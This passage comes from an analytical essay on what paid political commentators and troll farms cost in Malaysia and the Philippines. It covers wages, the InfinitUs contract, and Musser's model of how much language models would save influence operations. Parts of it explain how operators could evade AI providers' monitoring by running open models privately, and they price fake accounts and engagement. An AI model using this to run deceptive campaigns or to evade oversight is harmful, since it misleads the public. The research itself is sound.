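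Ibrahim reports that in 2017 the bureau had only about nine people monitoring online activity across all the states. They could hardly have supervised thousands of commentators individually. Some of the direction was also public, so supporters could follow it without a coordinator. In April 2017 Najib wrote on his blog that pro-government activists had been on the defensive for too long and that it was "now time to attack", according to The Edge Malaysia (2017).

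*Cybertrooper Politics in Malaysia* (Mohd Hed, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, describes stricter organisation. It draws on interviews with ten people, including politicians, academics, activists and cybertroopers. One informant compared cybertroopers to an army, with leaders, discipline and a clear line of command. He said a person with ten accounts has "10 cyberspace soldiers" who carry out any instruction they receive.

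In that description the soldiers are accounts, and one person may command many of them, so counting accounts would overstate the payroll. Passing one instruction to ten accounts also requires little judgement, so the job would suit a language model agent. But the informants are anonymous and the interviews were mainly about definitions, threats and controls, so the interviews are better evidence of how people in Malaysian politics think about cybertroopers than of how any particular team worked.

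### Wages, gifts and volunteers

Eight of the ten informants defined cybertroopers as people or groups paid by political actors. The UMNO bloggers who spoke to Ibrahim in 2017 said that most of them were volunteers. The accounts may differ partly because some informants use the word only for paid workers. But the bloggers also had reason to play down the money, because UMNO has never acknowledged paying them and readers are less likely to trust a paid supporter.

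One blogger, who wrote as Budak Sri Kinta, did not deny claims that groups working through the Prime Minister's Office paid cybertroopers between RM500 and RM3,000 a month, and that many also got phones and laptops. Party leaders gave him allowances towards his phone and internet bills. Another blogger, Faisal Rohban, who used his own name, said he had never taken money and that the usual reward was something like a power bank at an event.

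The top of that range, RM3,000, is the same as the rate for bloggers that Rizal gave in court almost three years later. This is some support for his figures, but it is not decisive, because Budak Sri Kinta was responding to claims already circulating, and Rizal could have heard them too.

Razak's anonymous source said that the IT bureau also set pay by type of work, with bloggers and website owners receiving different amounts than people who provoked arguments on social media. Some of the money reportedly came from the Special Affairs Department, a government body known as Jasa, and some from businessmen connected to Najib or other UMNO leaders. An UMNO budget would therefore leave out some of the money spent on the party's commentators.

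Syarul Ema Rena Abu Samah, a former UMNO blogger known as Ratu Naga, alleged much larger payments. She said some cybertroopers had received tens or hundreds of thousands of ringgit, and one had received RM3 million for an election-related project. RM3 million would have paid for Rosmah's whole team for two and a half years. She is a named insider, but she was talking about other people's income, and having joined the opposition in 2014, she had reason to embarrass her old party. Even if she was right, a payment of that size looks more like a contract than a wage, and the contractor could have spent it on writers, advertising or other expenses.

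The volunteers matter as much to the question of cost as the people on wages. About 3,500 people attended UMNO's convention for cybertroopers in November 2017. Paying each of them even RM500 would have cost RM1.75 million a month, more than 17 times Rosmah's budget. If most of them were volunteers, UMNO got a great deal of text and paid only for some phone bills and power banks, so a language model would have saved it little on that work.

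Rosmah had some unpaid defenders, if the bloggers her lawyer named were telling the truth, but Rizal described a team that worked for wages. Less popular clients probably have to buy a larger share of their commentary. If so, cheap text would help unpopular clients most, because popular ones already have supporters who write for free.

### When the money stopped

Barisan Nasional lost power on 9 May 2018, and central funding for UMNO's commentators stopped at about the same time. Rosmah's team also ended that year. Razak's report, published a month after the election, describes what happened to the commentators.

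The coordinators were the first to disappear after the 2018 election. "Now, our coordinators have all gone missing," the anonymous activist said, adding that headquarters had sent no word since. Some cybertroopers switched to Pakatan Harapan, the coalition they had spent years attacking. Others were freelancers whose work ended with the campaign. A few carried on because an UMNO division or branch, or a senior leader "with deep pockets", was still paying them. The new government disbanded Jasa, which removed one of the old sources of pay.

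The events of 2018 do not establish that the commentary depended on money, because UMNO lost more than its funding on polling day. Its commentators had been explaining and defending government policy, and there was no longer an UMNO government to defend. Coordinators who owed their position to a government office lost that position too. The freelancers would probably have stopped after polling day even if Barisan Nasional had won, because campaigns usually let staff go when they end.

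The commentators whom local divisions kept paying are more informative. They belonged to the same defeated party and had lost the same purpose, but they kept working, which suggests that money had an effect of its own. However, the report that they kept working comes from one anonymous activist, and the divisions that went on paying may have been those with the strongest reasons to keep fighting. Unpaid volunteers would make a better comparison, since they lost the election but no income. If they posted as much in June as in April, the missing pay could explain why the others went silent, but nobody seems to have counted the volunteers' posts.

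Whatever the cause, the shortage in June 2018 seems to have been of money and direction rather than of people who could write. The freelancers had the same skills as before, and presumably many of the same accounts, but nobody was paying them or telling them what position to take. A language model would have let a division with little money keep up the number of comments, but it would have been less help to a party that did not know what it wanted to say.

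One of Mohd Hed and colleagues' informants said that cybertroopers "follow whoever pays them", but the later record is less simple. In 2023, according to Malaysiakini's *'Engage sixth gear'*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's press secretary wanted the press secretaries of every ministry to work with cybertroopers led by Lokman Noor Adam, a member of UMNO's supreme council. UMNO was by then a partner in Anwar's coalition, so Lokman was helping his party's old enemy without having left the party. Five years after the funding collapsed, UMNO either still had people who could organise commentators or had found new ones.

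Demand for paid commentators continued after the change of government, though the clients were different. Anwar's government has since faced accusations of its own. Malaysiakini reported on a network of 263 accounts that appeared to fake support for him, and Focus Malaysia describes the row that followed. Eric See-To, who helped to oversee Barisan Nasional's social media operatives before 2018, quickly commented on the embarrassment.

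### Pay and hierarchy in 2026

The most detailed recent account of pay comes from the Malay-language newspaper *Kosmo! Ahad*, whose report Batam News Asia summarised in 2026. Its main source, a 45-year-old man identified only as Nazri, said that ordinary operators receive about RM2,000 a month, straight into their bank accounts, and that the chiefs who run a state earn RM5,000 to RM10,000. People who are more aggressive and better at manipulating public sentiment are worth more to the group. Nazri is an anonymous insider whose words have passed through at least two newsrooms, so his figures deserve much less weight than Rizal's.

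These pay figures are similar to Rizal's, however. By his account, the Facebook commentators on Rosmah's team received RM1,500 to RM2,000, and its leaders RM5,000. If both men are right, an ordinary commentator's nominal pay has barely changed since the 2010s, and inflation has reduced what it buys. Software that can write comments has been widely available since late 2022, yet clients are apparently still paying people about the same amount.

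A likely reason is that the RM2,000 mainly pays operators to follow the news, log in and post, rather than to write. Nazri said that party-linked coordinators brief the teams in WhatsApp and Telegram groups and supply prewritten comments, such as "the people are fed up". Operators sometimes post nearly identical sentences from different profiles so that readers will take them for a common view. When a whole team can use the same sentence, writing it adds almost nothing to the cost of each comment, with or without a language model.

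The accounts often come ready-made too, with passwords and some initial followers, so the operator supplies neither the text nor the audience. An agent that could run such accounts without getting them banned would threaten the operator's job far more than a chatbot that only writes. It could not so easily replace a state chief, if chiefs provide discipline and trusted contacts. Nazri said the people involved usually have ties to politicians, which suggests clients care who knows about the work.

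Liyana, a 24-year-old whom the newspaper also interviewed, said that success depends on sounding like an ordinary user, because people quickly become suspicious of a comment that is too formal. A language model could reword copied comments in casual speech, but Cabato found in 2025 that teams in the Philippines still pasted the same lines, so many teams apparently see little need to vary the wording.

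People are now paid for the same skills outside politics. Amir, 27, belongs to a WhatsApp group of 30 people whose "controllers" hand out tasks. He earns RM100 to RM200 for spending an hour or two posting praise, questions and false reviews in a livestream's chat. He would need ten to twenty of these sessions to earn what a political operator makes in a month. Political clients are therefore competing with shops and influencers for the same workers, which could raise wages for tasks that need people and speed the spread of any automated replacement for tasks that don't.

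Some people may also refuse the work on principle. In Sinar Daily's *Where is the moral line?*, the mufti of Kelantan, the state's senior Islamic legal authority, said that money earned by defaming others online is unlawful for a Muslim, and that whoever pays for the attack shares the responsibility. Such scruples could make attack campaigns harder to staff and give clients another reason to automate them. They do not seem to have caused a shortage of workers so far, since Liyana said the work was becoming more popular among students and other young people who were already online all day.

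## Spending records and estimates from the Philippines

Nobody in the Philippines seems to have submitted a payroll like Rizal's to a court, so the best figures for covert political spending there are estimates. The first came from *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023), a project separate from Gaw's interviews with brokers. It put the cost of influencers who covertly campaigned for presidential and vice-presidential candidates at 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos, or about 10.9 million to 27 million US dollars. The peer-reviewed journal version, *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025), gives the same totals.

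The estimate covers only influencers. It leaves out strategists' fees and most fake account operators, whose profiles have too few followers to qualify. It therefore can't show what share of an operation's budget goes to people who write comments.

### How the researchers found the accounts

The researchers collected posts about the election from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, from October 2021, when candidates registered, to polling day in May 2022. They kept accounts with at least 10,000 followers, or 1,000 on YouTube, and removed news organisations, government offices and the candidates themselves. This left 44,530 accounts.

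They then scored each account on up to 18 indicators, depending on the platform, in three groups:

- **Network** indicators measure how well connected an account is, and how often it shares the same material as others or links to known sources of disinformation.
- **Behaviour** indicators include sharing a link within seconds of other accounts, repeating the same text and imitating the name of a news outlet.
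- **Content** indicators count words that suggest partisanship, hostility, prejudice or conspiracy theories, or that present the account as an independent news source.

The researchers rescaled every indicator to run from 0 to 1, averaged the indicators within each group and added the three averages, giving a maximum score of 3. They classed an account as a covert campaigner if its score was unusually high for its platform, using a cut-off based on the spread of the middle half of the scores. The cut-offs were 0.25 on Facebook, 0.28 on TikTok, 0.10 on Twitter and 0.07 on YouTube. An account that averaged 0.05 for network, 0.20 for behaviour and 0.02 for content would score 0.27, which is high enough to be classed as a covert campaigner on Facebook but not on TikTok.

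After dropping accounts with fewer than four posts, the researchers reported 1,425 covert campaigners, about 3 per cent of the accounts they had screened, though their final counts for the four platforms add up to 1,424. A clustering program sorted the accounts by their pattern of scores into seven types: amateur commentators, hyper-partisan influencers, fan accounts for a politician, trend-followers who set politics to TikTok songs and dances, imitation news and entertainment outlets, mainstream internet celebrities, and polarising accounts that mainly attack the other side.

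The method identifies accounts that behave unusually, but it cannot confirm that anyone paid them. An enthusiastic volunteer may also post constantly, use the most popular hashtags and insult the other candidates. The researchers hoped that combining many indicators would exclude most volunteers, but they had no list of paid influencers to check their results against. They call their findings indicative rather than conclusive.

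Differences between the platforms add to the doubt. The method flagged almost 13 per cent of the TikTok accounts but only 1 per cent of those on Facebook. On TikTok, the researchers treated two accounts as connected if they used the same hashtag, which strangers can easily do. On YouTube, they took the connections from the site's recommendations, which an influencer can only partly control.

The method probably missed some paid influencers too. One indicator was whether an account seemed non-political but slipped in political posts. None of the accounts on the final list appeared to do this, although Georgina and the other anonymous influencers in Manila worked this way. The list may include vocal volunteers and omit some of the best-disguised professionals.

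### From accounts to pesos

The researchers calculated the cost by multiplying each account's number of election posts by an estimated price per post. Political work has no standard rates, so they obtained a public relations firm's records of what about 300 influencers had charged commercial brands. They fitted a curve to these records to estimate the price per post from an account's follower count. They applied TikTok's rates, which were the lowest, to all four platforms to keep the estimate conservative.

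| Platform | Accounts | Average posts | Average price per post (pesos) | Total if paid per post (million pesos) | Total with retainers (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 207 | 252 | 14,752 | 939.4 | 311.4 |
| YouTube | 584 | 51 | 16,337 | 460.6 | 213.5 |
| TikTok | 544 | 15 | 12,412 | 94.3 | 47.5 |
| Twitter | 89 | 57 | 10,328 | 42.2 | 25.7 |
| All | 1,424 | | | 1,536.5 | 598.1 |

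The totals differ from the product of the averages because accounts with more followers cost more per post and may post at a different rate. The follower figures behind the TikTok cost imply 657 accounts, so that row seems to include over 100 that are not on the final list. TikTok is a small part of the total, however.

The last column comes from a second calculation. Interviewees had said that politicians keep some prominent influencers on a retainer, a fixed fee that does not depend on the number of posts. The researchers had no data on the size of these fees, so they assumed that every account in the most expensive quarter received the same amount as the cheapest account in that quarter. If that amount were 2 million pesos, an influencer whose posts would have cost 10 million would count as 2 million. This can only lower the total, so the 600 million figure shows the effect of capping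 the largest bills. Gaw and colleagues call it a what-if analysis, and real retainers could be higher than the cap.

Facebook makes up 61 per cent of the higher estimate, mainly because its influencers posted so often. But they tended to share the same links and scripts. The calculation uses the same price for a repost as for a specially made endorsement, so a client who paid less for reposts would have spent much less on Facebook than estimated.

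The answer also depends on how many of the accounts were commissioned. The researchers priced unpaid work too, at the income the influencer could have earned elsewhere, so part of the total may be for work that nobody paid for. If volunteers ran half of the accounts, and those accounts had the same average price as the rest, actual spending would fall to between 300 million and 750 million pesos. If politicians also paid twice the commercial rate, spending would return to the original range. The interviews suggest that both errors are possible, since many of the influencers called themselves volunteers and others said that political work paid far more than commercial work.

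The breakdown by candidate is even weaker evidence. Using the lower estimate, the researchers assigned 351 million pesos to accounts that supported Ferdinand Marcos Jr., 135 million to those for Leni Robredo, 42 million to those for Isko Moreno and 1 million to those for Manny Pacquiao. Another 69 million went to accounts with no clear presidential candidate. Facebook and YouTube made up most of the Marcos figure, and pro-Robredo accounts had the larger total only on Twitter, at 18 million pesos to 7 million. These sums are grouped by whom the accounts supported, and the candidates may not have paid for that support. Channel NewsAsia's *Trolls for hire in Philippines* (2022) reported that Marcos publicly denied using trolls.

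The researchers assumed in their calculation that the price rises with the number of followers, so the estimate can't prove that campaigns pay for audiences. Evidence of what clients valued has to come from the prices people quoted.

### What clients paid extra for

Gaw and colleagues interviewed 21 people, including campaign staff, consultants and 11 influencers. Only 16 per cent of those they invited agreed to take part. The prices are therefore only a few examples, some second-hand, but they show which qualities made an influencer expensive.

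Some influencers changed sides for money. A consultant described negotiating a deal with a well-known influencer, who would receive 500,000 pesos a month, plus luxury vehicles, to stop attacking a politician and start praising him. In another case, a strategist paid someone close to a hostile influencer for information and learned that a politician was late paying the influencer. The strategist then made a generous offer, which the influencer accepted.

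Clients also paid a premium for attacks. One strategist said he wanted "angsty" influencers because political persuasion requires aggression as well as friendly appeals. A language model can write insults, but part of the premium compensated influencers for being willing to publish them and accept the damage to their own reputations.

Prices also seem to have risen as the election approached. One influencer turned down 25,000 pesos at the start of the election period, then 50,000, and finally 250,000 in the last two months. Since he kept refusing, some of the increase may have been ordinary bargaining.

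Fame had the largest effect on price. A consultant paid a famous influencer 3 million pesos for one short video and thought the response justified it. The leader of a small team that made memes and attack videos earned 20,000 pesos a month for 40 pieces, or 500 pesos each. The team supplied no audience, since it handed its work to a middleman instead of posting it. The influencer's video cost 6,000 times as much as one of the team's pieces.

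That comparison is the closest the Philippine evidence comes to a separate price for creative work. It suggests that political content was cheap to make long before language models could make it. Cheap content can also spread widely. The team's leader heard that one of its videos, which mocked the Marcos campaign's slogan of unity, had received 500,000 views, though he did not say how the middleman had distributed it.

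Other prices are consistent with this. GMA News' *PHL online troll earns between P30,000-P70,000 a month, leader bares* reported that an entry-level troll earned 30,000 pesos a month, as much as a known influencer could charge for a single post. The lowest figure comes from Ross Tapsell, a researcher at the Australian National University, who told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that some trolls were offered a dollar per post, or roughly 50 pesos.

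No interviewee said that a price was high because the writing was difficult. An advertising consultant came closest, saying that a commercial YouTube video could cost more than 300,000 pesos because it took so much editing. AI tools that edit video could reduce that cost, but a model that only writes text would hardly affect it.

### The strategist's share

Jason Cabañes, who did the Manila fieldwork with Ong, estimated in an interview with Channel NewsAsia that strategists keep 75 to 80 per cent of the money. If he is right, the influencers and fake account operators share at most a quarter, and replacing every operator with software would save only part of that.

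The estimate has almost no published support. Cabañes is well placed to judge, but the report of the interview gives no data or method, and the informants in his fieldwork would not say how campaigns were financed. It is also unclear whether the strategist's share is profit or has to cover expenses such as advertising, phones and accounts.

A strategist called Rosa told the same programme that she charged up to a million pesos a month to run a moderate operation for a national client. Subtracting 75 to 80 per cent would leave 200,000 to 250,000 pesos, enough to pay six to eight trolls and no influencers at the entry-level wage that GMA News reported. An operation of that size is possible, but small for the price.

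The percentage is also hard to combine with the estimate for 2022. If the 351 million pesos assigned to Marcos's accounts had all been real payments, and those payments were at most a quarter of the covert campaign's spending, that campaign would have cost at least 1.4 billion pesos, more than twice the 623 million that Marcos declared for his whole campaign. The declared figure may be far too low, but it seems likelier that the percentage does not apply to every operation. Some campaigns hire famous influencers directly, without a public relations firm. In Malaysia, Rosmah's aide also ran her team without an agency, and by his account nearly all the money went on wages.

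### The Chinese embassy and InfinitUs

At least part of one contract became public. On 24 April 2025 Francis Tolentino, then Senate majority leader, accused the Chinese embassy in Manila of paying a local marketing firm, InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, to run a troll farm. Santos (2025), in *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded ‘troll farm’*, reports that Tolentino cited an August 2023 service agreement that promised "keyboard warriors". He also showed a mock-up of a cheque from the embassy for 930,000 pesos.

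According to Tolentino, 11 people ran 330 Facebook accounts and 30 X accounts, and the fake profiles had 53,322 real people as friends. Some of this information apparently came from the firm's monthly report for November 2024, in which, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms*, the firm told its client about hundreds of fake accounts. A contractor has an obvious reason to exaggerate such numbers. Tolentino was a candidate in the May election and considered himself a target of Chinese interference, and he declined to hand out copies of the contract.

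Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) later confirmed much of the story from internal documents and interviews with two former employees. The documents included the August 2023 contract, which tasked InfinitUs with "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X, and progress reports for the embassy. Reuters identified at least ten Facebook accounts from what the firm called its "army", some active since 2020. Meta removed them for breaking its rules.

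The accounts praised the embassy's posts, spread negative stories about Western vaccines and criticised the Philippines' alliance with the United States. In November 2024 the firm reported an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported a law asserting Philippine maritime claims. His posts usually drew several dozen comments, but late that month the number rose into the hundreds. Many of the new comments made unsupported accusations of crime. Evidently, a fairly small team could carry out this kind of thread flooding.

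A former employee told Reuters that InfinitUs had also bought fake likes and followers for Ni Hao Manila, a media outlet it had designed to look Filipino-run. Outside the InfinitUs contract, the embassy funded awards for prominent Filipinos, worth roughly 850 to 3,440 dollars each. One recipient said her award came with no conditions, and another said he had accepted a plaque but knew of no money. The awards show that the embassy spent money on established voices as well as invented ones.

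The embassy and InfinitUs strongly denied the Senate's accusations, according to Robles in the *South China Morning Post*. The company also denied any "illicit digital activity", and China's foreign ministry told Reuters that Beijing does not interfere in other countries' affairs. The documents and the removed accounts make a general denial hard to accept. The sum is less certain, because Reuters did not report what the contract was worth and Tolentino did not say what period the cheque covered. If the cheque covered one month, it came to about 85,000 pesos for each of the 11 workers, enough to leave the firm a large margin over ordinary troll wages, but over three months it came to about 28,000 each per month, which would have left little margin.

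The embassy's money bought a small audience. The whole army had 53,322 friends, counting people once for each account they had befriended, while an average Facebook account in the 2022 study had about 205,000 followers. The firm also made little effort to disguise the accounts. One profile used a stock photograph of a "handsome Asian man", and three accounts posted almost identical reviews of businesses. A language model could have varied the reviews, but each Facebook account would still have had about 160 friends on average.

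### Why the money is missing from campaign accounts

Philippine candidates must file a statement of contributions and expenses after an election. The rules limit spending on advertising but traditionally have not covered most other forms of promotion. For the 2022 election, the Commission on Elections required candidates to report contracted "social media associates", including influencers. No candidate complied, according to Gaw and colleagues.

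The rule is hard to enforce because of how people arrange the work. Interviewees described deals without written contracts, and Rosa said her political clients preferred to pay in cash. Contractors separate from the official campaign do much of the hiring, which leaves the candidate with "no fingerprints on the weapon", in the words of the Los Angeles Times. Influencers have as much reason as politicians to stay quiet. A consultant compared the situation to a Mexican stand-off, in which either side could ruin the other's reputation along with its own.

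Even the records that exist are incomplete. A manager of one 2022 national campaign admitted to Gaw and colleagues that the campaign spent more than it declared. Officials had also blacked out most of the lines in some of the advertising contract reports that the researchers obtained from the election commission. A foreign client such as the embassy has no campaign account to file.

In May 2026 Melvin Matibag, director of the National Bureau of Investigation, asked Congress for a law against organised troll farms, fake accounts and AI-generated content used to deceive the public. He said the bureau has "no legal basis or legal cover" to go after troll farms (Escosio 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). It can act under the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 when fake accounts are used in financial or romance scams. Matibag said the bureau had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts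 with Meta's help since he took office.

The law he described would let the bureau monitor and pursue the networks behind the accounts, but it would not necessarily make anyone disclose who paid them. To reveal those payments, Gaw and colleagues had recommended that candidates report and document spending on influencers, and that the influencers register as contractors and pay tax on the income. Investigators could then compare tax records with a candidate's reported spending, although cash payments through a middleman could be missing from both.

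## Cost models: what an operation saves when writing becomes cheap

Neither Rizal's payroll nor the Philippine estimates show what clients spent on writing alone. To estimate what a client would save by using a language model, we have to start from the cost of a single comment, as researchers in the United States did in 2023. They found that a language model could remove most of the cost of writing. How much this would reduce the whole budget depends on what else the client pays for.

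### The forecast of January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues published their forecast about two months after ChatGPT was released. Many of their ideas came from a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, and the language models they had in mind often repeated themselves or became incoherent in long texts. The forecast therefore reflects what informed people expected before they had seen much real use.

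They expected cheap text to draw in new actors and to give hired firms that automated their writing an advantage over those that did not. Two small cases suggested that a newcomer would need few resources. One researcher adapted a freely available language model to imitate the forum 4chan and published more than 30,000 of its posts there. A student at Harvard Medical School answered a public consultation in Idaho with comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

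Goldstein and colleagues also expected existing campaigns to grow and try new tactics. An operator could test many versions of a message on one platform before spreading the best ones to other platforms, write a different article for each type of reader, or have a chatbot argue with one person at a time.

The prediction about new actors fits the Philippines poorly, because even candidates for mayor were using fake accounts there before language models arrived. The prediction about hired firms fits better, because Philippine brokers served several clients at once and could spread the expense of setting up a language model across those clients.

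The forecast included a short calculation that assumes a person checks everything the language model writes. The model saves money if checking enough drafts to find a usable one takes less time than writing a post. If one draft in five is usable, the checker has to read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post for the model to save money.

### Musser's equations

Micah Musser, who had worked on the forecast, developed this into a full cost model. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used five quantities:

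- **w** is the worker's hourly wage, between $1.41 and $9.53.
- **L** is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, between 5 and 25.
- **α** is how many times faster a person can produce and check a draft with a language model than write a post, between 2 and 10.
- **IC** is what the language model costs per draft, between $0.0006 and $0.024.
- **p** is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

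The wages and writing speeds come from press reports on Russian operations. Cyber Front Z, a St Petersburg group, expected 200 comments a shift, while Twitter operators at the Internet Research Agency had to write only five or six posts an hour. The range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI code completion. It is the weakest input, because checking a line of code is a different task from checking whether a comment sounds like a neighbour wrote it.

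A post written by hand costs:

w / L

With a language model, the client pays for checking each draft and for generating it, and has to divide by p because some drafts are useless:

(w / (αL) + IC) / p

At the middle of each range, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs the client 36 cents. With α at 6, the same worker can check 90 drafts an hour, at about 6 cents each, and the language model adds 1 cent per draft. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs about 9 cents, 74 per cent less than one the worker writes.

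Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even reliability, the share of usable drafts above which the language model is cheaper:

p = 1/α + (IC × L) / w

The middle values give 19 per cent. Musser instead drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and found an average of 25 per cent, because draws with slow checking raise the average. In 95 per cent of the draws, the result was between 12 and 51 per cent, and nearly all of the spread came from α.

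Musser reports savings of up to about 70 per cent of the cost of writing, for a highly reliable language model. If three in four drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million on average, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few domestic clients in Malaysia would have bought so much text. Rizal said he paid 30 commentators to work on Facebook. If each wrote 15 comments an hour for 200 hours a month, they would need more than nine years to write 10 million.

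### A Malaysian wage and 2026 prices

The anonymous operator Nazri put ordinary pay in Malaysia at about RM2,000 a month in 2026. That is about $489 at the exchange rate in The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), or $2.45 an hour for a 200-hour month. At 30,000 pesos a month, an entry-level troll in the Philippines would make about $2.73 an hour for the same hours, at 55 pesos to the dollar. Both wages fall in the lower part of Musser's range. Nobody seems to have published hourly output figures for either country, so the calculation below still uses 15 comments an hour and an α of 6.

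AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens written by its best model. It now charges 50 cents for the same amount from GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, and $50 from GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive. Competition has pushed down prices for the cheapest models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a price cut of roughly 80 per cent for Luna's predecessor in July. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, charges 60 cents per million tokens outside peak hours for its V4.1 Flash model, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

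Suppose that each draft takes 500 tokens of instructions and background and 40 tokens of output.

| | Musser's middle values | Malaysian wage, 2023 model cost | Malaysian wage, GPT-6 Luna | Malaysian wage, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $5.47 | $2.45 | $2.45 | $2.45 |
| Language model's cost per draft | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.00007 | $0.007 |
| Cost of a comment written by hand | $0.36 | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
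| Break-even share of usable drafts | 19% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Saving if 75% of drafts are usable | 74% | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| Money saved per million comments | $270,000 | $114,000 | $127,000 | $118,000 |

The percentage saved hardly changes, but the amount of money saved falls by more than half because lower wages leave less to save. Low wages also made a language model slightly harder to justify in 2023, but they no longer do at Luna's price.

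With Luna, a usable comment costs about 3.6 cents, nearly all of which is the checker's pay, so further cuts in the price of generating text would make almost no difference. Without the checker, a client could get a million comments for about $70, compared with about $163,000 for a million written by hand. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still want a person to check the text, except where the aim was only to distract people and quality did not matter. Thread flooding often comes close to that exception, but a carefully built character does not, because one clumsy caption can spoil it.

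The set-up cost is also small. In Musser's example, a client spends $600 adapting an openly available language model. At Malaysian wages, and with a checker reviewing the model's comments, the client would recover this after about 4,700 comments, less than two months of one person's output.

Musser's findings on monitoring also hold when the wage changes. An AI company can watch for propaganda and ban the customer, who then loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time setting up a new account. This penalty is a wage cost, so a lower wage reduces it along with the saving from using a model. At either the Russian or the Malaysian wage, the company would have to catch about 3 per cent of drafts before writing by hand became cheaper for the customer. Musser's own average was 4 per cent.

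Monitoring is much less effective if the client can switch to an openly available language model and run it privately. Musser calculated that if that model were 90 per cent as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets. Openly available models have since improved. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small models running on high-end consumer hardware could maintain a political persona well enough for covert work. It concluded that "the constraint is integration effort rather than basic capability".

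In two situations common in these countries, however, a language model would save no money on writing. The first is when junior staff in a Philippine politician's office post for no extra pay. For the campaign, w is then zero, so even a language model that costs a fraction of a cent is more expensive. The second is when staff copy text, as when Nazri's coordinators supplied one sentence for a whole team to paste. Pasting takes less time than checking a fresh draft, which puts α below 1 and the break-even share above 100 per cent, a level no language model can reach.

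Musser knew that operators copy text and argued that dividing a worker's wage by their total output already accounts for this. He added that a language model improves quality in a way his equations leave out, because varied text is harder to detect. That is a good reason to replace pasted comments with generated ones, but only where platforms remove pasted comments.

### From the cost of writing to the cost of an operation

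A saving of 70 per cent on writing is not a saving of 70 per cent on the operation. If writing makes up a share s of the budget, and a language model removes a fraction r of the cost of writing, the total falls by:

s × r

The client can also spend the savings on a larger operation. If the client can buy more of everything else at the same price, the old budget pays for an operation 1 / (1 − s × r) times as large. The table uses Musser's 70 per cent for r.

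| Budget | s | Fall in total cost | Size of operation for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked workers receive 20% | 0.20 | 14% | 1.16 times |
| Low-ranked workers receive 25% | 0.25 | 17.5% | 1.21 times |
| Nearly all wages, counted entirely as writing | 1.00 | 70% | 3.33 times |
| Nearly all wages, with half of the working time spent writing | 0.50 | 35% | 1.54 times |

The first two rows follow from Cabañes's estimate that Philippine strategists keep 75 to 80 per cent of the money. Both rows probably overstate the saving, because part of the remainder goes to influencers, who are paid largely for their followers.

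The third row resembles Rosmah's RM100,000 a month, which would fall to RM30,000. But this assumes that all of her team's work was writing. If a language model only drafted text, the team would still have to monitor, post and maintain accounts. Musser's calculation has the same weakness when applied to a whole payroll, because it divides the full monthly wage by the number of posts and so counts time spent searching for threads as a writing cost.

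The fourth row assumes, for illustration, that her team spent half its time writing. Nobody seems to have measured how commentators divide their time. If writing took only a quarter of the team's time, the saving would be 17.5 per cent, the same as for a Philippine operation in which low-ranked workers receive a quarter of the money. Savings in the two countries may therefore differ much less than their payrolls suggest.

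A client who pays by the month also saves nothing until someone is laid off. Musser points out that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for the size of their staff may not want to cut it. In Malaysia, some of the pay may be a reward for loyalty, as the gifts and allowances to UMNO bloggers seem to have been, and a party would not necessarily stop rewarding its supporters because it had found cheaper text. Private brokers have a clearer reason to economise because they can keep the savings, in which case the client's price may not fall.

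### What accounts and engagement cost

Musser assumed a propaganda office that already had accounts, so he left their cost out of his calculation. He noted that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it. Several groups have since collected prices for accounts and fake engagement, and the basic versions of both are cheap.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga buys fake engagement every year to test whether platforms remove it. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from ten suppliers. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 fake accounts, at a reported cost of €252. The exact sum is doubtful because they give the same total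 for a separate test with advertisements, but the ten cryptocurrency payments they traced came to about $230.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that an earlier test in the same series found that €10 bought about 200 fake comments in 2022. That is 5 cents each, including the account and the posting, or about a third of what a Malaysian operator's comment costs in the calculation above. At that price, suppliers cannot have spent much on the writing, and most of them would have been working without modern chatbots. However, a bulk supplier's comment may be only a few generic words, while a Malaysian operator can argue about that morning's news.

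Accounts cost even less. A new account usually needs a phone number that can receive a code by text message, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to these numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' prices for more than 500 online services and weights each service's average by how many verifications each vendor has in stock, according to its *Methodology*. In the year to July 2025, verifying a Facebook account cost 8 US cents on average worldwide, and an X or Instagram account 10 cents.

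Malaysian numbers cost somewhat more. On 23 December 2025, verifying an account with one cost 18 cents for Facebook, 13 cents for TikTok and $1.42 for WhatsApp, according to Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), and vendors offered more than 1.7 million Malaysian verifications. At 18 cents each, verifying the 330 Facebook accounts that InfinitUs allegedly ran for the Chinese embassy would have cost about $59.

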